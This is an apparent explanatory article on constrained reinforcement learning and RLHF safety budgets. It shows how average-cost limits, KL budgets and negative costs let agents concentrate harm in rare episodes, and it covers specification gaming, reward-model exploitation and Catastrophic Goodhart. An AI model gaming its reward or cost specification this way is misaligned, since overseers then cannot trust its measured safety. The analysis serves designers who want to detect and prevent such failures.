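# When constrained AI agents meet a cost budget but harm falls in rare or uncounted events

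## What a cost budget is and what it can miss

A cost budget is a limit on how much harm an AI agent may do while it carries out a task. The designer writes a rule that assigns a number to each harmful thing the agent does. The sum of these numbers is the cost of a run, and the average cost across runs must not exceed a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the designer watches the finished agent complete 100 runs. Ninety runs have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100. The average is 10, so the agent meets its budget even though one run in ten had a cost of four times the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives this example and also reports the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst ten runs, or 100.

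### The constrained problem

In this field, an agent is a system that chooses actions step by step. It has usually learned to do so by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for doing well. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, ending at the finish or the time limit, and the return, R, is the total reward the agent collects in it. A separate cost function assigns each step a number that stands for harm. The sum of these numbers over an episode is the episode's cost, C, and the cost budget, d, is the largest cost the designer allows.

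The standard mathematical model that ties these together is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the starting conditions, the reward, the cost and the budget. The problem is then to find the policy that solves:

maximize E(R) subject to E(C) ≤ d

E stands for expectation, the average over everything that varies between episodes: where the agent starts, chance in its own choices, and chance in its surroundings. The opening case passes because the problem limits only the average of C, not C in any single episode.

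Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention alternatives to limiting average cost, including limits on how often cost may pass a threshold, on the CVaR, and on the cost in each state separately. In practice, researchers have mostly still used the average. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe the limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted approach, and use it in their benchmark, *CRAX*.

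A claim that an agent "satisfies the cost constraint" can refer to either the discounted or the plain sum of its costs. Many versions of the CMDP discount future costs, so a cost t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a collision at step 500 carries less than 1% of the weight of a collision at the start. Benchmarks normally report the plain sum, and the budgets discussed here apply to it.

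### How a multiplier enforces the limit

The usual way to train an agent under such a limit is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price on cost. The training program looks for the policy that maximizes

E(R) − λ × (E(C) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price. Since λ × d is the same whatever the agent does, each unit of cost in effect takes λ off the reward. After every batch of episodes the program adjusts the price:

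new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − d), but never below zero

Here η is a step size that the designer picks. *Lagrange Multiplier*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, a software library for these methods, gives the update in this form. The update uses nothing from the episodes except their mean cost.

A worked update shows what follows. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, started λ at 1.0 and set η to 0.035. With those values and a budget of 25, the agent from the opening case produces a new multiplier of 1.0 + 0.035 × (10 − 25) = 0.475. The price of harm falls by more than half. Compare two other agents:

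| Costs over 100 episodes | Average cost | λ after one update |
|---|---|---|
| 90 episodes at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 0.475 |
| 100 episodes at 10 | 10 | 0.475 |
| 100 episodes at 30 | 30 | 1.175 |

At the next update, λ rises for the agent that never goes above 30 and falls for the agent with ten episodes at 100. The other half of training doesn't correct this, because the penalty is proportional to cost, so ten episodes at 100 reduce the objective exactly as much as a hundred episodes at 10. A refinement called PID control damps the swings in λ by also using the size of the latest excess and how fast it is changing, but it works from the same average.

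*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that, under its training method, the long-run average cost meets the limit if the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of updates. The proof does not bound how many episodes exceed the limit. The paper also describes a one-step problem in which the agent's learned cost predictor fails to register an unsafe action. The multiplier then rises forever while the policy stays unsafe, because raising the multiplier has no effect on an action whose predicted cost is zero.

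### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence about constrained agents comes from two related suites of simulated tasks. OpenAI released the first, Safety Gym, in 2019. In a cluttered arena, a robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. The robot can be Point (which turns and moves on a flat plane), Car (which has two driven wheels), or the four-legged Doggo. The clutter includes hazards (circles on the ground that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. The program rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe route.

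Ray and colleagues ran every episode for 1,000 steps and set the budget at 25. By default, a step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe in it and 0 otherwise, so the budget allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5%. The budget counts unsafe steps rather than accidents, so a robot that drives into a hazard and stays there for 25 steps uses as much of it as one that hits 25 vases in 25 separate steps.

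Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* after its link to the physics simulator lost support. They added new robots, camera input, teams of agents, and tasks in which a walking or running robot earns more reward by going faster but must respect a speed limit. They kept the cost limit of 25 in their comparisons, and Tomilin and colleagues were still using it in 2026. The constraint works well on the speed tasks by the usual measure. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, cut average cost by 98% and reward by 45%. The navigation tasks are more random and proved harder, and their costs swung above and below the limit.

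Even the average cost can exceed the limit, so it needs checking too. On the basic Point goal task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues measured average costs of 25.5 with the simple update above and 30.8 with the PID version, over ten training runs each. With the limit at 10, the PID version still averaged 27.5. They also note that people often set the limit arbitrarily, without checking how much it restricts the task. The limit of 25 is a convention of the benchmark, not an estimate of how much harm is acceptable on a factory floor.

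### Why designers chose a limit over a penalty

Instead of setting a cost budget, a designer can subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward and train as usual. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, a high enough fare makes reckless driving profitable. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

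Ray and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the second arrangement. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even if a fixed penalty leads to good behavior in the end, it doesn't account for harm done during training, which matters if the robot trains in the real world.

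*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) extends the case to deep learning generally. The paper constructs a small problem in which no fixed penalty works. Every coefficient below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit, and every coefficient above 1 gives one that is needlessly strict. The researchers also trained a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 did.

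Ramirez and colleagues' remaining argument, about accountability, matters most to somebody judging another team's agent. A team can lower a penalty coefficient and call it tuning. If the team has to state a limit, anyone can check it, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. This advantage applies only to the quantity under the limit. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a penalty may suit a proxy with no clear threshold, and a count of simulated contacts that stands in for harm often has none.

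### Three places for harm to remain

Ray and colleagues address a more basic criticism of constrained training, which is that it only moves the problem. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and mistakes there produce unsafe agents just as mistakes in the reward do. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over from one task to another better than a reward for assembling widgets. That seems right, but it leaves most of the criticism unanswered, because someone must still decide what counts as a strike and what cost to assign to each one.

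This kind of failure is called specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal specification of a task without achieving what its designer intended. Reward hacking is a closely related term that also has formal definitions. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over and collected the reward without stacking anything. A constrained agent's specification includes the cost function and the budget as well as the reward, and harm can remain in three places while the agent meets the budget.

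It can remain in rare costly episodes. That is the opening case: the cost function records the harm correctly, and the averaging hides it.

Harm can remain in events the cost does not count. Safety Gym's first-level goal task includes a small example by design. One vase stands in the arena among the hazards, and hitting it adds nothing to the cost. A robot could hit the vase in every episode and still have a cost of zero, so examining its highest-cost episodes would not reveal the collisions.

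Harm can also go uncounted when the designer did think of the event but the cost formula leaves a gap. In Safety Gym's second-level goal task, both hazards and vases carry a cost, but the combined cost of a step is 1 however many unsafe things happen in it. A robot already inside a hazard can therefore hit a vase without adding to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming describe the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium as adding the categories together, which closes this gap.

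None of this requires the agent to intend anything, since the multiplier is updated using only a subtraction and a step size. The ten bad episodes in the opening case may be the ten most crowded layouts, which the agent never learned to handle because its average cost was already under the limit. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behavior to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They also warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a gap that did no damage with one agent can matter with its successor.

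The first checks below use arithmetic to work out how much harm a given budget permits and whether safe cases can offset harmful ones, so they need no trained agent. The next checks cover the cost formula and the events it leaves out, then how to measure the worst episodes and tell whether an agent is exploiting the specification or has merely failed to learn the task. Choosing a stricter limit comes last because it depends on the results of the earlier checks.

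## Calculate the worst harm the budget permits

A budget on average cost limits how often an episode can go badly wrong, and a designer can calculate that limit before training. The calculation requires only the budget and a cost function that is never negative at any step. It gives the worst pattern of episodes that would still meet the budget.

### Two bounds from one average

Suppose a share p of episodes cost x or more. They add at least p × x to the average, and the other episodes can't bring it back down, since none of them costs less than zero. If the average is at most d, then p × x is at most d too, so

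P(C ≥ x) ≤ d/x

By Markov's inequality, a budget of 25 allows at most one episode in 40 to cost 1,000, and only if the other 39 cost nothing.

The same reasoning limits the conditional value at risk. Write CVaR(a) for the average cost of the worst share a of episodes. Those episodes add a × CVaR(a) to the overall average, so

CVaR(a) ≤ d/a

Under a budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes may therefore average 250. Here is what the budget allows over 10,000 episodes, if all the others cost nothing:

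| Cost of each bad episode | Largest share of episodes | Number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 2 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 4 | 2,500 |
| 250 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 40 | 250 |

These are the tightest bounds that the average alone can give, because an agent that incurs a cost of x in a share d/x of its episodes and 0 in the rest reaches both exactly. Trained agents can come fairly close. If the average cost is 19, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most 190, and Tetteh and Fleming measured 139 for an algorithm with that average.

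The length of an episode can tighten the bounds. In Safety Gym, for example, an episode has 1,000 steps and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so the worst 1% of episodes can't average more than 1,000, although the formula d/a would allow 2,500. If the cost function adds up several kinds of violation, the ceiling is 1,000 times the number of kinds. A designer should calculate this ceiling first, because concentrating cost in a few episodes does little damage if even the highest-cost episode possible is tolerable.

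The frequency bound can also be used to set the budget. A designer who will accept an episode costing 1,000 only once in 10,000 runs needs an average budget of 0.1 to guarantee that limit. That budget would also rule out an agent that touches one hazard for a single step in every fifth episode, since its average cost is 0.2. Limiting the average is a clumsy way to prevent rare disasters, so some designers limit the tail of the cost distribution directly.

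Both bounds require that costs are never negative and that the budget applies to the plain sum of costs. Costs can be negative if the cost function gives credit for unusually safe behavior. If the budget applies to the discounted sum instead, with γ at 0.99, an agent can behave safely for the first 138 steps of every episode and unsafely for the remaining 862 and still meet the budget. Its discounted cost is just under 25, but its plain cost is 862 in every episode.

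### When concentration pays

The bounds show how much harm the budget permits, but whether training leads an agent there depends on how much reward the costly episodes bring. Suppose a delivery robot has an average cost budget of 25 per episode and a choice of two routes. Route A earns 10 at cost 0, and route B earns 30 at cost 500. If the robot takes B in a share p of episodes, its average cost is 500p and its average return is 10 + 20p. The budget allows p up to 0.05, so the best mix earns an average of 11, and one episode in 20 costs twenty times the budget.

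The robot might also have a route C, which costs 25 and so uses exactly the budget in every episode. If C earns 12, the best policy is to take it always. If C earns 10.5, the robot does better by taking A nearly always and B occasionally. The break-even reward is 11, because B brings 20 extra reward for 500 of cost, or 0.04 per unit, and C must match that rate on its 25 units to be worth taking.

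The robot may still take B even when a good moderate route is available. Suppose C earns 12 but costs only 20. Taking C every time leaves 5 units of budget unused, and the robot can raise its return from 12 to 12.19 by taking B instead in about 1% of episodes. If C costs 25 and the designer doubles the budget to 50, the robot again takes B, this time in about 5% of episodes. In this example, the optimal use of the added budget is a few episodes that cost 500 each, rather than a little more of the same mild harm.

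The numbers in the cost function matter as much as the budget. If the designer had recorded B's harm as 5,000 instead of 500, the budget would allow B in only 0.5% of episodes. The mix would then earn 10.1, less than even the version of C that earns 10.5. Concentrating harm in a few episodes earns more reward when the most harmful options bring the most extra reward per unit of recorded cost, so undercounting severe harm makes concentration more attractive.

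### Why the best policy may be random

As the mix of A and B illustrates, the optimal policy for a constrained problem may need to randomize. Without a constraint, a finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time it reaches a given state. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 textbook on CMDPs. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses two of the textbook's theorems to show that there is an optimal policy in which the number of random actions in any state is at most the number of constraints.

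Very little randomness can be enough. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves for long-run averages that an agent with K cost constraints never needs to randomize in more than K states, so an agent with a single budget needs to randomize in at most one. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes an equivalent arrangement for tasks that end, in which the agent tosses a weighted coin once at the start and then follows one of two fixed policies that differ in a single state. The robot would go down A 95% of the time and down B otherwise.

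Mixing actions helps because the constraint applies to an average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares this kind of constraint with a rule that must hold at every step. With an average constraint, mixing a high-reward action that breaks the limit with a safe one can do strictly better than any single action, but the per-step rule removes this gain because every action the agent might take has to be safe.

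If an agent will act randomly in use, it should also act randomly in tests. Evaluators often switch this randomness off, as Tetteh and Fleming did by running each policy on its mean action. In such a test, a robot that picks B with probability 0.05 would take its usual route every time and show an average cost of 0. The layouts in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks still varied, so costly episodes could still appear.

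When an agent is trained with a Lagrange multiplier, its average cost during training can differ greatly from the cost of the agent that is saved. At λ = 0.04 the two routes are worth the same after the penalty, since 30 − 0.04 × 500 = 10. B is better below that value and A above it. Suppose a learner switches completely to the better route after each update, with the step size of 0.035 from the earlier worked example. One batch of episodes on B raises λ by 0.035 × 475, or about 16.6, and each batch on A lowers it by 0.875, so nineteen batches on A follow every batch on B. The average cost during training is 25, but the agent saved at the end takes either A every time, at a cost of 0, or B every time, at a cost of 500. Real learners change more gradually, but the training average still can't replace a test of the saved agent.

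### Concentration without randomness

An agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation can still produce the same pattern if its surroundings vary. Suppose the robot faces a new layout in each episode, and each layout has a shortcut. In 95% of layouts, the shortcut gains 1 at a cost of 25. In the other 5%, it gains 40 at a cost of 500.

Taking the shortcut in every common layout uses 0.95 × 25 = 23.75 of the budget and gains 0.95 on average. Taking it in every rare layout uses the whole budget, 0.05 × 500 = 25, and gains 2 on average. The shortcut gains 0.04 per unit of cost in common layouts and 0.08 in rare ones, so the best policy takes it in every rare layout and takes the safe route in every common one. The robot never chooses at random, but its episodes still cost 0 in 95% of cases and 500 in 5%, as in the mix of A and B.

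The agent also doesn't swing between routes here. When λ is between 0.04 and 0.08, the penalty makes the common shortcut unprofitable but leaves the rare one profitable. The average cost is then exactly 25, so the multiplier stops changing. In the training curves, the agent appears to have settled on its limit.

If the rare shortcut gained less than 20, the agent would spend its budget on the common shortcuts first. That would leave 1.25 of the budget, enough to take the rare shortcut in one rare layout out of 20, or one episode in 400, so the pattern would be much rarer but would still occur.

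The randomness can come from the environment instead of the agent. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that optimal policies without randomization exist for a class of CMDPs with atomless transitions, where no single next state has a positive probability. A robot arena where obstacles can land anywhere is roughly of this kind. If the surroundings vary enough, an agent can use the circumstances of each episode to determine whether it incurs a cost.

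A designer can check for this before training by listing the most harmful things the agent could do and estimating the gain and cost of each. Rough estimates are enough because the order of gain per unit of cost determines how the agent uses its budget. An agent may still fail to find the advantageous violation or recognize the layouts where it helps, but a more capable successor may succeed.

### The same arithmetic for a divergence budget

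Developers of language models often use a budget that has nothing to do with harm directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model makes mistakes, so they also keep the language model close to a base model, usually its own earlier version. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

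KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the base model gives response x, and P(x) is the probability after training. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) over the trained model's responses, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Developers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward. They either fix that multiple or adjust it to keep the divergence near a target, much as λ keeps average cost near a budget.

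The logarithm is negative for responses that have become rarer, so the two bounds above don't carry over as they stand. A direct calculation works instead. Suppose that training raises the probability of some event from q to α and scales everything else down evenly. The divergence is then

α × log(α/q) + (1 − α) × log((1 − α)/(1 − q))

For an event that starts at one in a million, this gives:

| New frequency | Divergence in nats |
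|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 |

Making the event a thousand times more likely uses about 0.006 nats of the budget. Each affected response changes by 6.9 nats, but only one response in a thousand is affected, so the average hides the change, as it hides the ten bad episodes in the opening case. If the event is a dangerous answer and the model handles ten million requests, the number of dangerous answers rises from about 10 to about 10,000.

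### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how much a model can gain in this way depends on whether the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the real usefulness of a response and X is the error. X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

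For any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the chance of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. Values above t then contribute at least c to the mean. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the original chance of exceeding t. In a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

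We can compare a heavy tail with an exponential one when c is 10. The chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ for the heavy tail and e^(−t) for the exponential one.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, raising average reward by at least 10 takes less divergence as the responses responsible for the increase become rarer and more extreme. With the exponential tail, the required divergence stays at about 10 nats. A companion theorem shows that for light tails in general, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded increase in average reward.

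Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. If usefulness is light-tailed but the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, there are models with enormous average reward, almost no divergence from the base model, and no more usefulness than it has. The paper is named for this case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a related result without using KL divergence. They found that the law is more likely to hold when the gap between goal and measure is long-tailed, and they distinguish optimization that is merely useless for the goal from optimization that harms it.

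Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training finds them. They think that under a fixed penalty weight, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which may leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about a cap on divergence. In their informal model, a system can adjust the quality of its responses and how often and how severely it exploits the reward model. Under a cap, it gets higher reward by making its exploits more severe, and compensates by exploiting less often or lowering quality, as in the robot's choice of route B. Their theorem covers usefulness, not harm, so a designer has to judge separately whether the extreme responses would be dangerous or just nonsense.

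### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, and found that both mostly looked light-tailed. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the plots for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would have used 13.35 nats of the budget, a large amount for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward.

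A sample of 30,000 draws can't rule out the rare events that matter most here, because a one-in-a-million event has only about a 3% chance of appearing in it. The search for high-scoring sequences partly makes up for this, but the researchers acknowledge that it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Later work supports the finding for ordinary use but undermines it for models under optimization. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They made the tails heavy artificially by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, then trained a language model on the result with a KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model not used in training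 rose at first and then collapsed.

Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because it used an unmodified reward model. They trained a model to attack it with strings of tokens that didn't have to make sense. With a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, while the outside score rose and then fell. The setup made the attack easier, since the reward model saw the response without the prompt. Even so, measuring a light tail before training doesn't guarantee that it will stay light.

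Zhang and colleagues got steadier results in both experiments with Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that penalizes large changes in probability more heavily. When an event's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.69 nats, over a hundred times the KL figure. However, they gave both penalties the same weight, and Rényi divergence at orders above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

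Measuring tails is error-prone. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates held steady across different thresholds. Zhou studied toxicity scores, not reward models, but the same errors would be easy to repeat with reward models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to make the tail much heavier, by 0.28 on the standard index of tail shape, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts. Scores that can't go above 1 also produced false signs of heavy tails, which disappeared when Zhou rescaled the scores.

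A light tail doesn't guarantee safety either. The reassuring half of the theory assumes that the error is independent of usefulness, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. In their example, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of usefulness, but it is large only for mediocre responses, so selecting for extreme reward brings no improvement. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and found a case where large errors go with low usefulness and, among heavy-tailed errors, the lighter ones make usefulness fall faster, which reverses the usual ranking.

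One remedy, bounding the reward, doesn't require measuring the tail. Kwa and colleagues note that it prevents the catastrophic case, because a rare response can then add only a limited amount to the average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, responses that occur once in a thousand times can't add more than 0.001. But the remedy works less well when extreme outcomes are possible. In their example, if the designer of a stock-trading agent clips its reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

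## Check whether safe cases can offset harmful ones

The bounds on concentrated harm fail if the cost function gives safe behavior a negative cost, because one very safe case can then make room in the budget for much more harm elsewhere. The first step is to find the lowest cost the function can produce.

Call that number −m. Adding m to every cost makes them all non-negative, so Markov's inequality applies again and gives

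P(C ≥ x) ≤ (d + m)/(x + m)

If the average cost must be at most 0 and no cost can be negative, no case may have a positive cost. If safe cases can cost −10, up to two-thirds of cases may cost 5. If costs have no lower bound, limiting the average does not limit the share of harmful cases.

### Negative costs for safe answers

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced a way of training language models that uses negative costs. It adds a second scoring model to ordinary RLHF. The reward model scores how helpful a response is, and the cost model scores how harmful it is. Apart from the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, training then aims to

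maximize E(R) subject to E(C) ≤ 0

where the averages run over prompts and over the model's responses to them.

A cost of 0 represents an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe. People compare the harmfulness of two responses to the same prompt and label each one safe or unsafe. The cost model is trained to give the more harmful response a higher cost, and to place safe responses below 0 and unsafe ones above it. A single response counts as safe if its cost is at most 0, but the constraint applies only to the average cost.

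In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show the problem with two prompts. The model's response to the first has a cost of −10, and its response to the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. They call this safety compensation. The −10 could also offset a hundred responses with a cost of 0.1 each.

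Training does not correct this, because the Lagrange multiplier falls whenever the average is below the limit. Peng and colleagues think researchers settled for the average because standard reinforcement learning can handle it, whereas enforcing a condition on every response would require searching an enormous space of possible texts.

### Counting only the positive costs

Rectified policy optimization replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so a safe response can't offset a harmful one. Costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, and their average rises from −2.5 to 2.5. The new average is 0 only if every response is safe.

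In each batch, the training program separates safe responses from unsafe ones and uses the safe ones only to make the model more helpful. For the unsafe ones, it balances helpfulness against harm using a penalty weight. After every batch, this weight grows by a step size times the average positive cost. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it never falls, although the researchers cap it.

They compared the two rules on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, using three sets of training prompts chosen so that the model's average cost started above, close to, or below the limit. When the average started below the limit, nearly half the responses were unsafe at the start, and training under the average limit made the model no safer. When it started close to the limit, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe at the end of training under the average limit, compared with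 only a few under the rectified rule. They ran each comparison five times with different random seeds.

They also tested finished models, including versions of Llama3.2-3B, on prompts not used in training. The two middle columns below come from the cost model, and the last column gives the share of responses that GPT-4o rated safe.

| Model and training | Average cost | Responses within the limit | Rated safe by GPT-4o |
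|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, at the start | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, average limit | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, at the start | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, average limit | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The fifth row is the most important for judging an agent because its average of −6.92 looks well within the limit, yet nearly one response in four exceeded it. The rectified version cut that to about one in twelve without becoming less helpful, as measured by the reward model. Both rectified models scored slightly above their starting points, while both average-limit models scored below theirs.

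It is less certain how much of the improvement came from rectification. The rectified Llama run used a learning rate 2.5 times that of its comparison run. The rectified Alpaca model was compared with a model Dai and colleagues had already released, rather than one trained alongside it. The training curves are better evidence that safe responses can offset unsafe ones, since they show unsafe responses persisting while the average is within the limit.

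The cost model's scores are also weak evidence here, because the same model supplied the costs during training. A language model that had learned to exploit its mistakes would score well. GPT-4o, a partly independent judge, also rated the rectified models safest, but with much lower percentages. Most of the prompts in that evaluation were different, and many were malicious instructions or requests for hateful text, so the drop reflects harder prompts as well as a different judge. The choice of judge does seem to matter, since on Alpaca GPT-4o rated SACPO, another method that limits the average cost, safer than Safe RLHF (59.50% against 51.16%), while the cost model had put Safe RLHF ahead by ten points.

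Rectification also doesn't prevent harm from being concentrated in a few very bad responses, because it still averages the positive costs. An average of zero would rule this out, but training didn't reach zero in these experiments.

### More confidence in the same average

A guarantee with high confidence sounds like a solution, but it depends on what the guarantee covers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep part of the data aside for a final safety test. The test calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost:

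upper bound = sample average + t × (standard deviation/√n)

Here n is the number of test responses and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns no model. The chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is provably at most δ, a number the designer picks, if the sample average is normally distributed and users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

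If half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test responses and δ at 0.1, the upper bound on the average is about −2.35, so the model passes. A larger test would estimate the average more precisely but still pass the model, even though half its responses are unsafe.

The training step may discourage offsetting more than the guarantee does, because it adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. That multiple shrinks as the batch grows. With the researchers' recommended settings, the half-unsafe model would score about 2.7 in batches of 64, which exceeds the training limit, but about −1 in batches of 1,024, which satisfies it. The standard deviation also rises when some responses are unusually safe, so it penalizes harm only indirectly.

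In Chittepu and colleagues' 30 trials with a small model, the procedure never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit. Their cost model also classed 97% to 99% of responses as safe across three language models. These percentages are hard to interpret because they trained the cost model only on comparisons and dropped the step that uses safe and unsafe labels to set the zero point. Training on comparisons depends only on the difference between two costs, so it doesn't determine where zero lies. Adding 100 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well.

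### Is a limit on every response too brittle?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the average on purpose. Their method also uses a rectified penalty, but they apply it after averaging:

| Rule | Penalty before weighting, for costs of −10 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Average first, then rectify (Certifiable Safe RLHF) | max(−2.5, 0) = 0 |
| Rectify first, then average (rectified policy optimization) | (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 |

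Whether offsetting is possible depends on the order, so a method described as "rectified" may still allow it. The term "certifiable" needs checking too. Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost will exceed its limit by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. For example, if rewards can reach 10 and the designer tolerates an excess of 0.05, the weight must be at least 200. In practice, however, they use a fixed moderate weight.

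The cost model gives each response a number between 0 and 1, which removes the largest source of credit because a safe answer can't have a negative cost. If the average cost is limited to 0.1, for example, at most 20% of responses could cost 0.5 or more. Safe responses still leave room under the limit for unsafe ones, but the designer can calculate the maximum share.

They say they keep the average because a limit on every response would mean optimizing against the worst possible one, which they call "brittle". This is a fair objection to the literal constraint. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so a strict ban on positive costs may be impossible to satisfy, and one extreme response could dominate training. Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model that is safe on every response may be impossible. But their method uses the average positive cost rather than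 the single worst response, so one response with a cost of 5 in a batch of 128 raises that average by only 0.04.

Pandit and colleagues' criticism of the Safe RLHF cost model is a better argument for their position. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response is to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored that response as unsafe. It did the same with a flat refusal to help someone get sensitive information from government databases, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

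They trace part of the problem to the training data. Five responses to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the cost model to rank the responses can push a harmless one's cost above zero, where it counts as harmful. Under a limit on average cost, negative costs elsewhere offset such errors. A rectified rule counts negative costs as zero, so nothing offsets the errors, and training would push the model away from its own harmless refusals. A designer who stops offsetting therefore needs a cost model that is accurate near zero, and should have people check a sample of the responses it scores just above zero.

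### Comparing whole distributions

Work in 2026 has mostly kept the average limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF and uses it in its experiments. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same limit but applies the trade-off while a frozen model generates text.

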